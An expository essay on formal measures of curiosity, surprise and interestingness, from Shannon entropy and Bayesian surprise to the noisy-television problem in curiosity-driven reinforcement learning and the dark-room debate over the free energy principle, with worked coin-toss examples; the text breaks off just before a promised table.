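# Fun, surprise and interestingness as formal objectives, and whether they can be separated from task performance

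## What it means to make fun or interest an objective

Fun, surprise and interestingness can make an experience worth attention even when it serves no further purpose. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and economics have tried to turn them into quantities that one could compute for a given observer and experience, and that a machine could maximise. Their proposals conflict, as a small example shows.

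Suppose an agent (a person, an animal or a program that observes and acts) can watch only one of three channels at a time. Every second, each channel shows a 0 or a 1. The first is a clock that alternates between 0 and 1, as the agent already knows. The second is random static, in which each symbol is an independent flip of a fair coin. The third follows a hidden rule. It shows a 1 when the previous symbol differs from the symbol four places back, and a 0 when they agree, so it repeats the sequence 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0. Each cycle has eight 1s and seven 0s, so an agent that only counts symbols will mistake this channel for static. Remembering the last three symbols hardly helps, but an agent that has spotted the rule can predict every symbol from the last four.

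Nobody has given the agent a task. Which channel should it watch?

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) equates interest with progress in compressing what an agent has seen. On this theory, both darkness and white noise are boring to an agent that sees nothing else, because the dark soon becomes fully predictable and the noise never does. Data with a hidden rule are more interesting than either for as long as the agent has something left to learn about the rule.

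People seem to agree, up to a point. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) asked 25 Princeton undergraduates to guess numbers between 0 and 100 generated by a virtual machine. In some games, roughly like the clock, the machine displayed the number before the guess. In others it drew numbers uniformly at random, or from a bell curve whose centre the students could gradually learn. The students rated the displayed-number games most boring, followed by the random games and then the learnable ones. In a second experiment, 20 students could quit a game at any time. They stayed longest in the learnable games, although the displayed-number games offered the most points. But the students were also performing a task, since accuracy earned them points in both experiments and money as well in the second.

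*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) gave people something closer to a free choice, with messier results. In each of 250 rounds, 382 online participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes. People told to play as they wished showed a slight preference for the easiest family, spending on average 33% of their rounds on it and 23% on the random one. People told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 37% on the random family, more than on any other. Individuals varied a lot, however, and nearly three in ten of those with no goal still mastered all three learnable families.

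None of this tells a designer what number to put into a machine. For that, one needs some vocabulary.

### Objectives, rewards and predictions

An objective function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and an agent that maximises it picks the actions with the highest expected number. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the objective is usually a sum of rewards, which are numbers the program receives step by step.

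Suppose a designer gives an agent one point for every correct guess of the next symbol. In a hundred seconds, the agent earns 100 points at the clock and about 50 at the static, whatever it does. With the hidden rule, it earns about 50 per hundred seconds until it works the rule out, and 100 afterwards. If points are the objective, the agent can do no better than stay at the clock, which the Princeton students declined to do. Making interest an objective means replacing the points with some other number.

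The points are an example of task performance, which is how well an agent scores on a goal or loss function (a score where lower is better) set by something other than its own curiosity. The goal may come from a designer, an employer or the body's need for food. Schmidhuber makes much the same distinction when he separates satisfying curiosity from "externally given problems".

Nearly all the competing measures start from a predictive model, the part of an agent that assigns probabilities to what it will observe. After a 0 on the clock channel, the model assigns probability 1 to the next symbol being a 1. On the static channel, it assigns probability one half. These probabilities are beliefs that depend on what the agent knows, so two agents watching the same screen can reasonably hold different ones. The hidden-rule channel is deterministic, but an agent that hasn't yet learned the rule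 is right to give each symbol probability one half.

Bayes' rule updates beliefs by multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by how many times more probable it made the observation than its rival did. A newcomer might think it equally likely that the third channel is static or that it follows the rule above. If the next symbol follows the rule, it had a probability of 1 under the rule and 1/2 under the static hypothesis, so belief in the rule rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After four such successes in a row, it reaches 16/17, or about 94%, though a single failure would reduce it to zero.

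### Bits, entropy and log loss

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, measures information with logarithms. With base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so the result of two fair coin tosses contains two bits.

Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, of a set of probabilities:

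H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. Apart from the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that meets three demands we might make of a measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when someone splits one choice into two successive ones.

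The clock therefore has an entropy of 0 bits per symbol and the static has 1. For the hidden rule, the entropy of the same channel depends on the observer. It is 1 bit per symbol for a newcomer who gives each symbol a probability of one half, and 0 for an agent that knows the rule and remembers the last four symbols.

Entropy doesn't depend on what a message means. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". So a page of random letters contains more bits than a page of a novel, which is one reason not to expect entropy by itself to measure interest.

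The usual score for a predictive model is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0.42 bits if the model gave the observed symbol a probability of 3/4, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and infinite if it gave 0. An agent minimizes its expected log loss by stating exactly the probabilities it believes.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, Q, lies from another, P:

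D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

If an agent watching the static wrongly believes that 1s come up three times in four, then P is 1/2 for each symbol, Q is 3/4 for 1 and 1/4 for 0, and the divergence is 0.21 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.19 bits, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. It can also be used to compare an agent's beliefs after an observation with its beliefs before.

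An agent's average log loss equals the entropy of the source plus the divergence of the agent's model from the source. For the mistaken agent on the static, this is 1 bit plus 0.21 bits, or 1.21 bits per symbol. Learning can remove the divergence but not the entropy.

A newcomer who assigns probability one half to every symbol has a loss of 1 bit per symbol on both the static and the hidden rule. The loss on the static is all entropy and can't be reduced, whereas the loss on the hidden rule is all divergence and would be zero for anyone who knew the rule. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would at first have no reason to prefer either channel, but as it learned the rule it would drift to the static and stay there. This failure is known as the noisy television problem.

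### Intrinsic is not the same as internal

A reward for prediction error is intrinsic because its size depends on the agent's own model, knowledge or abilities, not on success at an assigned task. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan separate the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, which concerns the kind of reward, from the distinction between internal and external rewards, which concerns where the reward originates. Confusing the two can lead readers to think that "intrinsic" means the reward comes from inside the agent.

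Their example is a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it to avoid being punished by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, since nobody else is pressuring him, but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. If he finds a maths problem as much fun as a video game, his motivation is internal and intrinsic. These motives can also mix or nest. When a child who loves tennis but dislikes cycling rides a bicycle to the court, the ride is extrinsically motivated even though the tennis is intrinsically motivated.

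Machine-learning papers do not all keep these distinctions separate. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines extrinsic reward as reward that comes from the environment or from objects outside the agent. This definition does not fit hunger. As *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out, the hunger signal arises within the animal, yet the animal looks for food in order to get the food. The same problem applies to a robot that earns reward for a full battery. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead defines the two types by their relation to the task, with extrinsic rewards relating directly to the task objective and intrinsic rewards "often disentangled from specific task objectives". Many systems add the two together, with a weight that sets the balance.

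*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses another criterion, defining an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. The point for a correct guess on the hidden-rule channel is extrinsic by this definition, since it is the same for the first correct guess and the thousandth, whereas a reward for learning the rule is intrinsic because it stops once the agent knows the rule. The test is useful but imperfect, because Oudeyer and Kaplan also count as intrinsic some rewards that do not depend on the agent's history, such as a reward for strong correlation between its senses at a given moment.

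Their own definition avoids the phrase "for its own sake", because a distinction based on whether an activity is a means to something else can turn out circular. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s grouped novelty, surprisingness, complexity and ambiguity as "collative" properties, meaning that they all depend on comparing pieces of information. Berlyne stressed that the uncertainty involved was subjective and depended on the observer's own probabilities. On this account, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons and not on what the information is about. A reward for any unexpected reading from any sensor meets this definition, but a reward for keeping a sensor at 37 degrees does not, because its designer must know that the sensor reads temperature.

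Rewards that pass the test can still favour different channels. Among those that Oudeyer and Kaplan list as intrinsic, one grows with prediction error and favours the static. Another grows as prediction error shrinks, so it favours what is familiar, in this case the clock. They consider it reasonable to call this reward intrinsic, even though it usually won't lead to exploration. A third rewards improvement in prediction and favours the hidden rule while the improvement lasts.

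### Three senses of "separable"

Whether interest or fun can be separated from task performance is several questions, and people can disagree about it just because they are answering different ones.

A quantity is separable *in definition* if its complete formula has no term that refers to performance on an assigned task. The entropy of a predictive model's forecast meets this condition because its formula contains only probabilities. A reward for improving predictions is less clear-cut, because improvement has to be measured by some score, such as log loss. Log loss measures task performance when a designer fixes the data and demands low loss on it, but less clearly so when the agent chooses its own data and uses log loss only to track its learning.

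Separability *in effect* depends on whether an agent that pursues the quantity also succeeds at tasks, which it may or may not do when the formula never mentions a task. Suppose the agent spends an hour on the hidden rule out of curiosity. The hour was useful if a designer later rewards correct guesses on that channel, but if the designer was rewarding only guesses on the clock, the agent has given up 3,600 points for nothing. Schmidhuber says that interestingness has no built-in connection to external rewards like the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, which makes it separable in definition. But he also assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only speed up the solution of tasks, and he openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

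The remaining sense concerns *value*, meaning whether the quantity is worth having for its own sake. Suppose the agent works out the hidden rule, then the screen goes dark for good and the knowledge never earns anyone a point. No task score can settle whether anything good happened in that hour. Behaviour alone can't settle it either. Ten and colleagues cite earlier studies in which humans and other animals sought information "as a good in itself", but those studies show only what they seek, and people also seek things that do them no good. Engineers often want curiosity for what it brings. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes an intrinsic signal as a way to drive the learning of skills that are not useful yet but could be later. An engineer who builds such a signal into a robot has written a reward with no task in it, but may value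 it only as a means to better performance.

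## Surprise as improbability and as change of belief

Someone has two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. She picks one at random and starts tossing it. An observer sees only the results and tries to work out which coin it is. If the first toss lands heads, how surprised should the observer be?

One way to answer is to ask how improbable the result was. Surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer's predictive model gave to what happened:

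surprisal = −log₂ p(observation)

Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of an observation's probability, which is also the log loss for that observation. If an observer thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, heads has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 and a surprisal of 0.415 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits.

Another way is to ask how far the result moves the observer's beliefs. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observer's beliefs after the observation (the posterior) from their beliefs before it (the prior), summed over the hypotheses h:

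Bayesian surprise = Σ p(h | observation) log₂ [p(h | observation) / p(h)]

After a head, the probability of the fair coin falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and that of the double-headed coin rises to 2/3. The Bayesian surprise is 1/3 × log₂(2/3) + 2/3 × log₂(4/3), or 0.082 bits. A tail rules out the double-headed coin, so the surprise is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Itti and Baldi proposed this definition in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* and named its unit the "wow".

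| Event | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First toss lands heads | 0.415 | 0.082 |
| First toss lands tails | 2 | 1 |
| Tails after ten heads in a row | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Either result from a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 |

Once the observer has seen a tail, they know the coin is fair, so every further toss has a surprisal of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of zero. In general, Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal of an observation minus its average surprisal under the hypotheses, weighted by the observer's updated beliefs. The first tail had a surprisal of 2 bits, and a tail from a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the Bayesian surprise of the first tail was 1 bit.

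The two measures also give different results for freak events. Suppose either coin has one chance in a thousand of landing on its edge. If it does, the surprisal is about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero, because the event was equally improbable with either coin. Itti and Baldi consider this a merit of their definition, since an outlier that doesn't help distinguish between hypotheses carries no useful information. Most people would still be startled if a coin landed on its edge. A defender of Bayesian surprise could reply that real people hold more than two hypotheses, including some in which the friend is playing a trick, and that such a landing makes those more probable.

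An agent deciding whether to watch a toss doesn't yet know the result, so it has to average over the possible results. Information gain is the Bayesian surprise the agent expects from an observation before making it. For the first toss this is 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.311 bits. Surprisal gives the same figure. The expected surprisal of the first toss is 0.811 bits. Someone who already knew which coin it was would still expect 1 bit from the fair coin and 0 from the other, an average of 0.5 bits, and the difference is 0.311 bits. However many times the friend tosses the coin, the observer can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in total, because that was the initial uncertainty about which coin it was.

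### Eighteen definitions

Researchers have proposed many other measures of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) analyses ten of them, most in two versions, for a total of 18 definitions. The versions differ in how they allow for abrupt changes in the world, such as the friend secretly swapping coins between tosses. The taxonomy groups the definitions into four conceptual classes.

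*Prediction surprise* measures how unlikely an observation was or how far it fell from a forecast. Examples include the squared error of a numerical prediction, surprisal, and one minus the probability of the observation.

*Change-point detection surprise* is about whether the world has changed. The main example, Bayes factor surprise, divides the observation's probability under the agent's original beliefs by its probability under the agent's current beliefs. After ten heads, the observer gives tails a probability of 1/2,050, down from 1/4 at the start, so a tail has a Bayes factor surprise of about 500. If the friend sometimes swaps coins, the observer should suspect that she has just done so.

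*Confidence-corrected surprise* accounts for how committed the agent was to its beliefs. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, distinguish unlikely events from unexpected ones. A driver who parks at a shopping mall beside a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate has seen an improbable car, but isn't surprised, having expected no particular car. In another example, two colleagues each give a candidate one chance in four of becoming chief executive. One expects a particular rival to win, while the other has no opinion and gives all four candidates the same chance. If the candidate gets the job, surprisal is 2 bits for both, but the committed colleague has more reason to be surprised. Faraji and colleagues propose measuring surprise as the divergence between the agent's current beliefs and those that someone with no prior opinion would form from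 the new observation alone.

Surprise as a change of belief has been used to explain a joke about two goldfish in a tank, in which one tells the other to man the guns while it drives. The listener assumes "tank" means a fish tank until the mention of guns changes the meaning to a military one. This explains why the joke needs its set-up, though many overturned beliefs aren't funny.

*Information gain surprise* includes Bayesian surprise, which compares the agent's beliefs about hypotheses before and after an observation, and a variant called postdictive surprise, which compares its forecasts instead. When the first toss lands tails, the observer's probability of heads on the next toss drops from 3/4 to 1/2, and the postdictive surprise is 0.19 bits.

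Bayesian surprise has more than one definition. Itti and Baldi use the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, while Modirshanechi and colleagues use the divergence of the prior from the posterior. For a coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the two definitions nearly agree on the first head, giving 0.082 and 0.085 bits respectively. If the first toss is a tail, Itti and Baldi's definition gives 1 bit and the other gives infinity, because the tail reduces the probability of the two-headed coin from one half to zero.

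Other measures look different but are interchangeable in practice. If one always rises when another does, no experiment that correlates surprise with brain activity or pupil size can tell them apart, provided that the analysis allows for curved relationships. Surprisal and one minus the probability always rise together. Squared error rises with them when the agent's forecasts are bell curves of a fixed width. Bayes factor surprise is indistinguishable from surprisal whenever the agent's original beliefs make every observation equally probable, as they do in nearly all the experimental designs that Modirshanechi and colleagues tabulate. Bayesian surprise, however, does not always rise with surprisal. A toss of the coin known to be fair has more surprisal than the first head but less Bayesian surprise.

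### Novelty

Researchers often use "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue against this in *Novelty or Surprise?*, citing two neuroscientists who called a naked man's entrance into a classroom a novel event because it was unexpected. In their definitions, something is novel if the agent has not met it before and surprising if it conflicts with an expectation. Detecting novelty therefore requires checking memory, while detecting surprise requires a prediction but no search through past experience.

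Suppose the clock channel, which alternates between 0 and 1, shows 0 twice in a row. The second 0 isn't novel, since the agent has seen thousands of them, but it is surprising because the agent firmly expected a 1. A sequence of 100 symbols of random static is almost certainly new to the agent, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, but it isn't surprising because the agent expected an unfamiliar jumble. Its surprisal is still 100 bits, which is another sign that surprisal doesn't track surprise in the everyday sense.

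In practice, novelty is often treated as a matter of degree, and the agent gets a bigger reward for situations it has rarely met. Programs can estimate novelty by counting how many times the agent has visited each situation.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent receives surprisal as its reward. If the friend's coin is double-headed, an endless run of heads gives only 1 bit in total, because each head is less surprising than the last. A coin that the agent already knows to be fair gives 1 bit per toss. The agent therefore gets the most reward by tossing the fair coin forever instead of the friend's, although it will learn nothing.

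An agent drawn to the static has the same problem in a maze with a television that shows random images. At first, the agent's model predicts everything badly, so every corridor is rewarding. As the agent explores, its prediction errors shrink in the corridors but stay large in front of the television. Reinforcement learning makes the agent repeat whatever has brought the most reward, which is soon watching television. This behavior does maximize its reward, so the agent hasn't malfunctioned.

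According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy-TV problem emerged almost as soon as Schmidhuber used prediction errors as rewards in 1991. One later response was to predict only those features of a scene that help the agent work out which action it has just taken. A television that plays by itself has no such features, so the agent ignores it. This method fails if the agent has a remote control, because the images then depend on its actions.

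Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in one of their 54 simulated environments, a three-dimensional maze with a television that the agent could control. The agent's reward was surprisal, which they calculated as the squared error in predicting features of the next image. Adding the television drastically slowed learning, and although agents sometimes recovered, they took much more training to do so. The experiment is old and covers only one family of rewards, but it showed that the problem can occur in working agents.

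### Ways out and what they cost

Bayesian surprise and information gain avoid the trap in principle. Once an agent is sure that the images are random, another random image doesn't change its beliefs, so the agent gets no reward for seeing it. Barto and colleagues note that Schmidhuber and his co-workers had used this quantity as a curiosity reward before Itti and Baldi defined it as surprise.

One drawback is that the agent has to track its belief in every hypothesis. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that this can be intractable, so practical systems approximate it. Another is that the result depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. The channel with the hidden rule repeats a 15-symbol cycle containing eight 1s. An agent that considers only how often each symbol appears will settle on a frequency of 8/15 for 1s. Its beliefs then stop changing, so the same reward that led it away from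 the static also leads it to abandon the only channel with anything to learn, before it has discovered the rule.

Confidence-corrected surprise doesn't solve this problem. To an observer who knows the coin is fair, every head has a confidence-corrected surprise of 1.58 bits, because someone with no opinion would take it as evidence for the double-headed coin, while every tail has a surprise of zero. An agent rewarded for this kind of surprise would therefore keep getting reward from heads forever.

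*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that counting visits reliably avoids noisy televisions in small grid worlds. Counting isn't feasible, however, where almost every situation is unique. A related novelty method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for images on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the reward fades as the image becomes familiar. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), such an agent would ignore a television that flips between a few preset pictures, but could watch an endless series of new images forever.

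*BAMDP Shaping* also describes a reward based on the change in prediction error from one moment to the next. Turning towards the television increases the error and earns a reward, but looking away cancels that reward, and continuing to watch adds nothing. The gains and losses largely cancel over a whole run, so such a reward can guide an agent that already has a task but gives an agent without one little to pursue.

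Another approach changes how the agent represents what it sees. The method in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) learns to represent successive frames as similarly as possible. Random images then all get nearly the same representation, which is easy to predict. But a representation that discards rapid changes may discard some that matter. Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, stable over time and sufficient to capture everything important, but none of the four kinds they compared was sure to be all three.

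A more direct approach is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. Researchers call irreducible uncertainty aleatoric and reducible uncertainty epistemic. Of the 0.811 bits of expected surprisal on the first toss of the friend's coin, 0.5 are aleatoric and 0.311 are epistemic. We can calculate this split only because we have a complete list of hypotheses. An agent that hasn't discovered the hidden rule predicts that channel no better than the static. If it estimates the noise from its own prediction errors, it may treat the rule as noise too and never earn a reward for studying it. No formula can determine from the errors alone whether a pattern remains to be found. Schmidhuber's early remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error over time, an idea he later developed into his theory of compression progress.

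### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise attracts human attention. Eight people aged 23 to 32 watched selections from 50 video clips, with four viewers for each clip. The clips lasted over 25 minutes in total and included crowded outdoor scenes, video games, news, sports and commercials. The researchers tracked the viewers' eyes and analysed 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

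A program computed six measures for every part of the picture. Three described still images: variation in brightness, density of edges, and entropy. The other three were motion, Bayesian surprise, and how much a spot stood out from its surroundings. The researchers compared each measure's values where people looked with its values at random locations.

Surprise performed best of the six measures, scoring nearly 20% higher than the next best, standing out, and 60% higher than entropy. Overall, 72% of saccades landed on places more surprising than average. The figure rose to 76%, 80% and 84% for saccades to places where two, three or all four viewers had looked. Still, a map of where the other three viewers were looking predicted a viewer's gaze better than any of the six measures.

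The program's "beliefs" concerned only low-level features such as colour, orientation and motion, and didn't represent what the clips showed. That makes its success impressive, but it also limits what we can learn about interest from the experiment. A glance takes a fraction of a second, and people glance at plenty of things they don't care about. The result does fit the prediction that the Bayesian surprise of randomly coloured pixels soon fades, like that of a light that keeps blinking, even though the pixels keep exciting detectors of colour and motion.

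More surprise may not always attract more attention. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found that rhesus monkeys with no goal and no reward for looking attended most to moderately surprising events. Human infants show a similar preference. A designer who wanted to imitate this would need a reward that peaks at a middle level of surprise, and would have to choose that level.

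### Surprise over a stretch of learning

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, criticize both older measures. They illustrate the problem with surprisal by imagining a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Every landing point is very improbable, so its surprisal is high, but someone who understands the board learns nothing from where the dart lands. They object to Bayesian surprise because each new observation moves the posterior less as data accumulate, so an agent may overlook a rare event that matters. Their example is the J particle, which lives unusually long for its class. They say a single sighting would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes.

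How stubborn an agent becomes depends heavily on its hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times and then tails. For an observer deciding whether the coin is fair or double-headed, the tail has a Bayesian surprise of about 1,000 bits. For an observer estimating the coin's frequency of heads, who started with every frequency equally likely, the tail has a surprisal of about 10 bits but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.6 bits. The complaint about stubbornness is therefore fair for agents that refine an estimate, but not for those that keep a rival hypothesis.

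Wang and colleagues also object that both measures judge one observation at a time, and that both raise an alarm only when surprise is high, so neither reliably detects that learning has stalled. Their alternative uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

The information gain from a coin toss is an example of mutual information, in this case between the identity of the coin and the result. Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the inputs and outputs of a system that an agent is studying. They define mutual information surprise as the estimate after n + m observations minus the estimate after the first n, and they derive upper and lower bounds within which this difference should stay if the true mutual information hasn't changed.

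The researchers tested the measure on a simple rule, in which the output is the remainder when the input is divided by 10. The agent began with 100 samples of inputs between 0 and 30. When it then explored inputs up to 100, the measure stayed within its bounds. The measure fell below them when the agent observed the same input a hundred times, and again when random digits replaced the outputs, as on a noisy television. It rose above them when the researchers removed noise from the system or introduced a region with new output values. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise, calculated one observation at a time, mostly fluctuated without a clear pattern. In a simulation of pollution mapping, a controller that used the new measure to adjust four sampling strategies reduced their average errors by 24% to 76%.

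The measure also rose above its upper bound when the agent jumped between widely separated inputs, as far out as 500, without checking any of them. Wang and colleagues treat this as a warning of overconfidence, and their controller responds by exploring less. That response makes sense when the measure is used to monitor learning, but using it as a reward would encourage the agent to keep jumping.

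## Surprise in predictive processing

Predictive processing is a family of theories about the mind and brain, according to which the brain's core aim is to minimize its prediction errors. An agent rewarded for surprisal does the opposite and seeks out surprises. The most ambitious version of predictive processing is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that all living things behave in ways that keep their surprisal low over the long run.

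A human body survives only within narrow ranges of temperature, blood sugar and hydration, so it spends nearly all its life inside them. An accurate model of that life assigns a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees and a very low probability to 30 degrees. The long-run average of surprisal under such a model is the entropy of what the body senses, and a body that stays within these ranges keeps that average low.

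### Free energy as a bound on surprisal

A brain usually can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to add up the probability of an observation under every possible cause. The theory therefore uses a substitute, variational free energy. Let o be an observation, s the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(s) the agent's working beliefs about s. Then

F = D(q(s)‖p(s | o)) − log₂ p(o)

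Free energy is the sum of the surprisal and the divergence of the agent's working beliefs from the ones Bayes' rule would give. Since a divergence can't be negative, free energy is never less than surprisal, and the two are equal when the agent's beliefs exactly match the ones Bayes' rule would give.

This formula still contains the surprisal, so it doesn't help with the calculation. The same quantity has another form that does:

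F = D(q(s)‖p(s)) − Σ q(s) log₂ p(o | s)

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) calls the two parts complexity and accuracy. Complexity is how far the beliefs have moved from the prior, and the other part is large when the beliefs explain the observation poorly.

If the coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed lands heads on the first toss, the surprisal is 0.415 bits. An observer who ignores the result and still gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 has a complexity of 0 and an accuracy of −0.5 bits, so F, which is complexity minus accuracy, is 0.5 bits. An observer who correctly updates to 1/3 for fair and 2/3 for two-headed has a complexity of 0.082 bits (the Bayesian surprise) and an accuracy of −0.333 bits, so F is 0.415 bits, the lowest value any beliefs can give.

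Perception can reduce free energy only down to the surprisal. To reduce it further, an agent has to change what it observes, for example by moving, eating or closing its eyes. Active inference is the theory that action also minimises free energy.

### The dark room

If living things minimise surprisal, why don't they find an empty dark room, which is highly predictable, and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate on this question as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

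Friston answers that surprisal depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any moment and divides the other 99% evenly among nine sights on a busy street. The street is far more varied than the dark room, but each sight on it has a surprisal of only 3.2 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for each moment of darkness, so the creature should leave the room. Some cave-dwelling animals have evolved to expect the dark, so they can stay in it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore treats the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

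However, the arithmetic works only if the creature doesn't learn. After a week in the room, an ordinary learner would give darkness a probability close to 1 and feel no pressure to leave. Some expectations must therefore persist despite the evidence, and the theory has to explain which ones.

Thornton illustrates this point with camera robots that film football matches. The robots all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently, so they react differently when a pink blob appears in the picture. One expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. Another expects fine textures, so it wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If the model can be chosen freely enough, almost any behaviour reduces surprise. Friston replies that selection would favour the robot with the lowest average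 free energy in its environment. Clark is sympathetic but objects that this comparison requires a task and a period over which to average, and he doesn't see where the theory supplies either. In Friston's view, the task is just to keep free energy low for as long as possible.

The argument resumed in 2020 with Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem*. To the obvious reply that a person in the room would get hungry, they answer, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Expecting hunger is different from being motivated by it. They also argue that Friston's reply makes the theory either false or trivial. It's doubtful that people hold predictions about how long they linger in rooms. But if a theorist can add such a prediction whenever one is needed, then people dance because they predict that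 they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised on the same grounds in 1959.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend the idea that brains make optimistic predictions. A starving animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar, and the mismatch drives it to look for food. How firmly an expectation resists evidence depends on its precision, which is the confidence the brain attaches to it. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth. Other expectations gain it through habit or from other people, so a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh those about food. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that ordinary psychology also gives circular explanations, such as attributing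 charity to a desire to be charitable.

Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what someone wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, not a feast. A theorist must therefore know a person's desires to tell which predictions are optimistic, but predictive processing was supposed to do without desires. Sun and Firestone also imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room to meet every bodily need, and they doubt that anyone would stay even then. Finally, they point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much may bring less cash, whereas a mechanism that makes predictions come true should make her drink more.

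Another defence is that leaving the dark room raises prediction error for a while but teaches the creature things that lower it later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues therefore argue in *Curious Inferences* that a creature minimising surprise over long periods has to be curious now. This explains exploration better than a built-in dislike of dark rooms does, and it can make testable predictions about, for instance, eye movements. But Sun and Firestone ask how long the period is, and why a terminally ill patient would take an exciting trip or anyone would replay a favourite song. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

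The defenders do show that a surprise-minimiser need not stay in a dark room. It stays out because some of its expectations function as goals and it looks far enough into the future. An engineer can accept this, since goals written as probabilities are still goals, but it weakens the claim that minimising surprise explains why people want what they want.

### Expected free energy

An agent that plans has to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. In active inference it does so with expected free energy, which handles goals openly. The agent has two sets of probabilities. Q contains its honest predictions, and p̃ describes the observations it would like, with high probabilities for the ones it prefers. For a plan π, the expected free energy is

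G(π) = E[log₂ Q(s | π) − log₂ p̃(o, s)]

where E is the average over the hidden states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan.

Splitting the formula takes two steps. The agent has wishes about observations but honest beliefs about what causes them, so we can replace p̃(o, s) with p̃(o) × Q(s | o). We then collect the terms that concern hidden states:

G(π) = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[log₂ Q(s | o) − log₂ Q(s | π)]

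The first part, the pragmatic term, is small when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. The second, the epistemic term, is the information gain. It has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks information. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the same two terms as an expected cost and an expected information gain.

Suppose an agent can toss either the friend's coin, which provides 0.311 bits of information and has a 3/4 chance of heads, or a coin it knows is fair. The table shows the expected free energy of each toss under three sets of preferences, and the agent picks the toss with the lower value.

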